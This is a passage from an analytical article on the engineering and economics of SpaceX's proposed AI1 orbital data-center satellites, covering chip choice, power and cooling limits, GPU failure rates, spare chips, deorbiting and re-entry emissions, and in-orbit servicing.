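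NVIDIA has a similar advantage in software, because its CUDA tools work both on the ground and in orbit. Google's TPUs use different software, so SpaceX would have to adapt and retest its programs before flying those chips.

The only change of chip so far suggests that the June interface was not very flexible. Musk raised AI1's power ratings in July, reportedly so that the satellite could carry a Vera Rubin rack. SpaceX could easily change the satellite to suit the computer because neither had flown, but it won't be able to do this after launch.

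### A better chip on the same power

On the ground, an operator can sometimes bring in more electricity and cooling for a hungrier chip. A satellite's arrays and radiators set a fixed limit, so the useful measure is how much work a chip does per kilowatt:

gain in total computing = gain in work per chip ÷ increase in power per chip

Suppose a later chip draws twice the power of today's and does three times the work. The table divides the 120 kW equally among the chips, and each share includes power for switches and other support parts.

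| | Today's chip | Later chip |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.67 kW | 3.33 kW |
| Chips on 120 kW | 72 | 36 |
| Work per chip | 1 | 3 |
| Total work | 72 | 108 |
| Total memory at 288 GB per chip | 20.7 TB | 10.4 TB |

The satellite carries half as many of the later chips, but each does three times as much computing, so the total rises by half. A buyer who compared only the chips would expect it to triple. If memory per chip stays the same, the satellite's total memory falls by half, so it might be faster but hold fewer models. Each later chip would need twice the memory to avoid this.

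Cooling limits could take away most of the later chip's gain in computing. If the later chip is the same size as today's, twice as much heat flows through the same area of cold plate, and the temperature difference between chip and coolant doubles. If the chip slows down at 84°C and today's difference is 20°C, the coolant can average 64°C with today's chip, and AI1's panels would shed about 104 kW. With the later chip, the coolant could average only 44°C, and the panels would shed about 75 kW. Total computing would rise by 9 percent instead of 50. Better cold plates, or a chip that spreads its heat over a larger area, would avoid this loss.

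Ground racks are drawing more power, which makes the satellite's power limit more pressing. Lockwood reports that Nvidia showed its first Kyber prototype in 2025 as a 600 kW rack, four times AI1's original peak power. SpaceX can use part of such a rack, as Kyber Galaxy seems to do with the layout, or build a bigger satellite.

### Terafab and the supply of chips

A payload that accepts any vendor's chips also helps protect SpaceX against a chip shortage. SpaceX warns in its share-offering filing that it can't currently secure the chips it needs, according to Tom's Hardware. SpaceX requires significantly more chips than are currently available to US firms, according to the headline of a fuller account of the filing that Kenney links to.

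The numbers explain the warning. At 72 GPUs per satellite, 10,000 satellites would need 720,000 GPUs and a million would need 72 million.

Being able to change vendors helps if Nvidia falls behind or raises its prices. It helps much less in a general shortage, because Nvidia and Google both depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for processors and on the same few companies for stacked memory.

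SpaceX's longer-term plan is Terafab, a chip factory it intends to build with Tesla. TechInsights (2026) describes a $55 billion factory with Intel as a path to chip independence, and Notebookcheck says it will use a 2-nanometer process, among the most advanced. If Terafab works, SpaceX could design a chip around AI1's limits, such as one that tolerates hotter coolant and runs at the satellite's own voltage. It could also trade some peak speed for a longer life, which a company selling mainly to ground data centers has less reason to do.

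The filing also warns that Terafab may not succeed, according to the same headline. Advanced chip factories take years to build and more time to reach a good yield, the share of chips that work. Neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run one, though Intel has. Terafab also needs a source of stacked memory. The first AI1s will therefore depend on Nvidia, and Terafab indicates what SpaceX would like to fly in the 2030s more than what it will fly in 2028.

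### How many of 72 GPUs last five years

Radiation is only one reason chips fail. Solder joints crack, memory stacks develop faults and power circuits burn out. These failures happen on the ground too, but on AI1 nobody can replace the broken parts.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large language model, reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' stacked memory caused 72. The 54 days amount to about 2,420 GPU-years of operation, so at the same rate 100 GPUs would have about six GPU faults and three memory faults a year.

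Meta counted interruptions, not dead chips, and a restart may have fixed some of them. The table therefore shows results for several assumptions about how many were permanent failures. All the results are also based on the assumptions that the failure rate is constant over the five years and that Rubin GPUs are as reliable as H100s, which are two generations older.

| Assumption | Failures a year per 100 working GPUs | GPUs left of 72 |
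|---|---|---|
| A third of GPU and memory faults are permanent | 3 | 62 |
| All GPU faults are permanent, no memory faults are | 6 | 53 |
| All GPU and memory faults are permanent | 9 | 46 |
| The same, plus the highest radiation rate that Google's test allows | 12 | 39 |

It is reasonable to expect about 50 to 60 chips to survive. Running the chips on the ground first should remove many of the weak ones and improve these figures. Hotter coolant and repeated heating and cooling would make them worse. So would faults in shared parts, since one failed power circuit could disable a whole blade of four GPUs.

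The surviving GPUs are only useful if software can regroup them. If an operator permanently divided the 72 GPUs into nine groups of eight, and 53 GPUs scattered at random survived, fewer than one group on average would still have all eight. But the NVLink switches connect every GPU to every other, so software could form six new groups of eight and keep five GPUs in reserve.

If AI1 lost a quarter of its GPUs, it would lose less than a quarter of its computing speed, because the remaining GPUs could each use more power and run faster. On the satellite's June average of 120 kW, each of the 72 GPUs would get only about 830 watts, but with 53 left, each could get about 1,130 watts. The payload would lose between nothing and 18 percent of its peak speed, depending on how well the chips turn extra power into speed. It would also lose 26 percent of its memory.

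The same effect softens the wear on the solar arrays, because fewer chips share the power as the arrays weaken.

### Spare chips, reduced operation or early replacement

If six of every 100 GPUs failed each year, SpaceX would have to launch 98 to have 72 working after five years. The 26 spares would add about 180 kg if the computer's mass grew in proportion. The switch chips in a GB300 rack have no port for a 73rd GPU, so a similar layout would also need new switches. SpaceX could instead launch 72, hold eight back as spares and sell the output of 64, but running all 72 slightly slower would be better as long as power limits the computer's output.

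Running a satellite at reduced capacity adds no launch cost. As its chips fail, the satellite takes on less work, and the rest of the constellation makes up the difference. This suits independent requests to a trained model, but it would work much less well for a customer who has rented one whole satellite.

Replacing satellites early looks expensive if failures are the only reason to do it. At the same failure rate, an average of 62 GPUs would be working over a five-year life and 66 over a three-year life. SpaceX would have to build and launch 67 percent more satellites to gain 6 percent more working GPUs.

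Newer chips are a better reason to replace a satellite, though perhaps not as soon as in a data center. If work per kilowatt rises by half every two years, a new satellite would do about 2.8 times as much as a five-year-old one on the same power. Scientific American expects operators to replace onboard chips every five to six years. On the ground, old chips take up electricity and floor space that new ones could use. An old AI1 doesn't use up a new one's power, because each satellite has its own solar arrays, and the sunlight is free. As long as SpaceX has room in orbit, it gets more computing by adding new satellites and keeping the old ones that still work than by replacing them. The argument weakens once the constellation approaches its licensed maximum, or if tracking and controlling an old satellite costs more than its output earns.

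### Fuel and disposal

An operator has to retire a satellite while it still has enough fuel and working equipment to dispose of it. With one electric thruster like that on SpaceX's Starlink V2 Mini, lowering a 2.1-ton satellite from 600 to 300 km, where the air soon drags it down, would take roughly 15 kg of propellant and 24 days of thrust. That is a small fuel reserve, but the thruster, flight computer and pointing system must all still work.

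Altitude largely determines how long a dead AI1 stays in orbit. One tumbling at 600 km with its large arrays open would probably fall within one to seven years, depending on how much solar activity expands the upper atmosphere. At 1,000 km it could take a century. The FCC generally requires satellites in low orbit to come down within five years of finishing their mission.

The FCC approved altitudes from 500 to 1,002 km, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). AiSeek's *FCC authorizes up to 1 million SpaceX Starmind satellites* (2026) reports that the FCC deferred SpaceX's request to leave satellites from above 600 km in graveyard orbits, which are set aside for dead spacecraft. The missing debris plan affects four of the six proposed altitude bands, according to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026).

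The first satellites will fly just below some Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). Dead satellites lose altitude, so they would endanger anything in lower orbits, including Starlink, more than the Canadian satellites above. A million satellites with five-year lives would mean 200,000 retirements a year, or nearly 550 a day. If 1 percent failed before they could steer themselves down, 2,000 a year would drift through the orbits below.

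The rest would burn up in the atmosphere, at about 420,000 tons a year if each satellite weighs 2.1 tons. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit*, a Saarland University paper described in Scientific American, calculates that a solar-powered orbital data center could cause ten times the emissions of one on the ground, including launches and re-entries. Andreas Schmidt, a co-author, says most of the extra emissions come from rocket stages and hardware burning up, which forms pollutants that can deplete the ozone layer. Starcloud, which wants to build orbital data centers, estimates that their carbon emissions would be ten times lower than on the ground, but it compares them with a center that runs on natural gas. SpaceX could avoid burning up rocket stages by making Starship fully reusable, but the satellites would still burn up.

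### Discarding working arrays and radiators

Replacing the whole satellite to get new chips seems wasteful. The computer makes up about half a ton of the satellite's estimated 2.1 tons, so about three quarters of the mass SpaceX would discard is arrays, radiators, batteries and structure, much of it still working.

Reusing those parts would save less money than their mass suggests. At an assumed launch price of $500 per kilogram, lifting another 1.6 tons costs $800,000. A robotic servicing vehicle that cost $50 million would have to make 63 successful visits to recover its price from those launch savings. Including the money saved by not buying new arrays and radiators would lower that number, perhaps by a lot, but SpaceX hasn't published what they cost. Each visit would also need a new computer, fuel and time.

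The old parts would also have to last twice as long. At the space station's pump failure rate, a cooling loop with one spare pump has an 84 percent chance of lasting five years but only a 58 percent chance of lasting ten. The solar arrays would produce less power by then, and the radiators' coating would be darker. SpaceX would have to build every satellite with more margin, and therefore more mass, for a servicing visit that might never happen. The new chip would also be limited to the old satellite's power, whereas a new satellite can have arrays and radiators sized for it.

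Replacing whole satellites is the sensible choice for AI1 if Starship makes launches cheap. Servicing them in orbit becomes more attractive as the constellation grows. When thousands of satellites follow nearly the same orbit, one servicing vehicle could move between them on little fuel, and regulators may by then object to burning up hundreds of thousands of tons of hardware a year. Satellites launched before then would need couplings that a robot can open, and SpaceX doesn't appear to have announced any for AI1.
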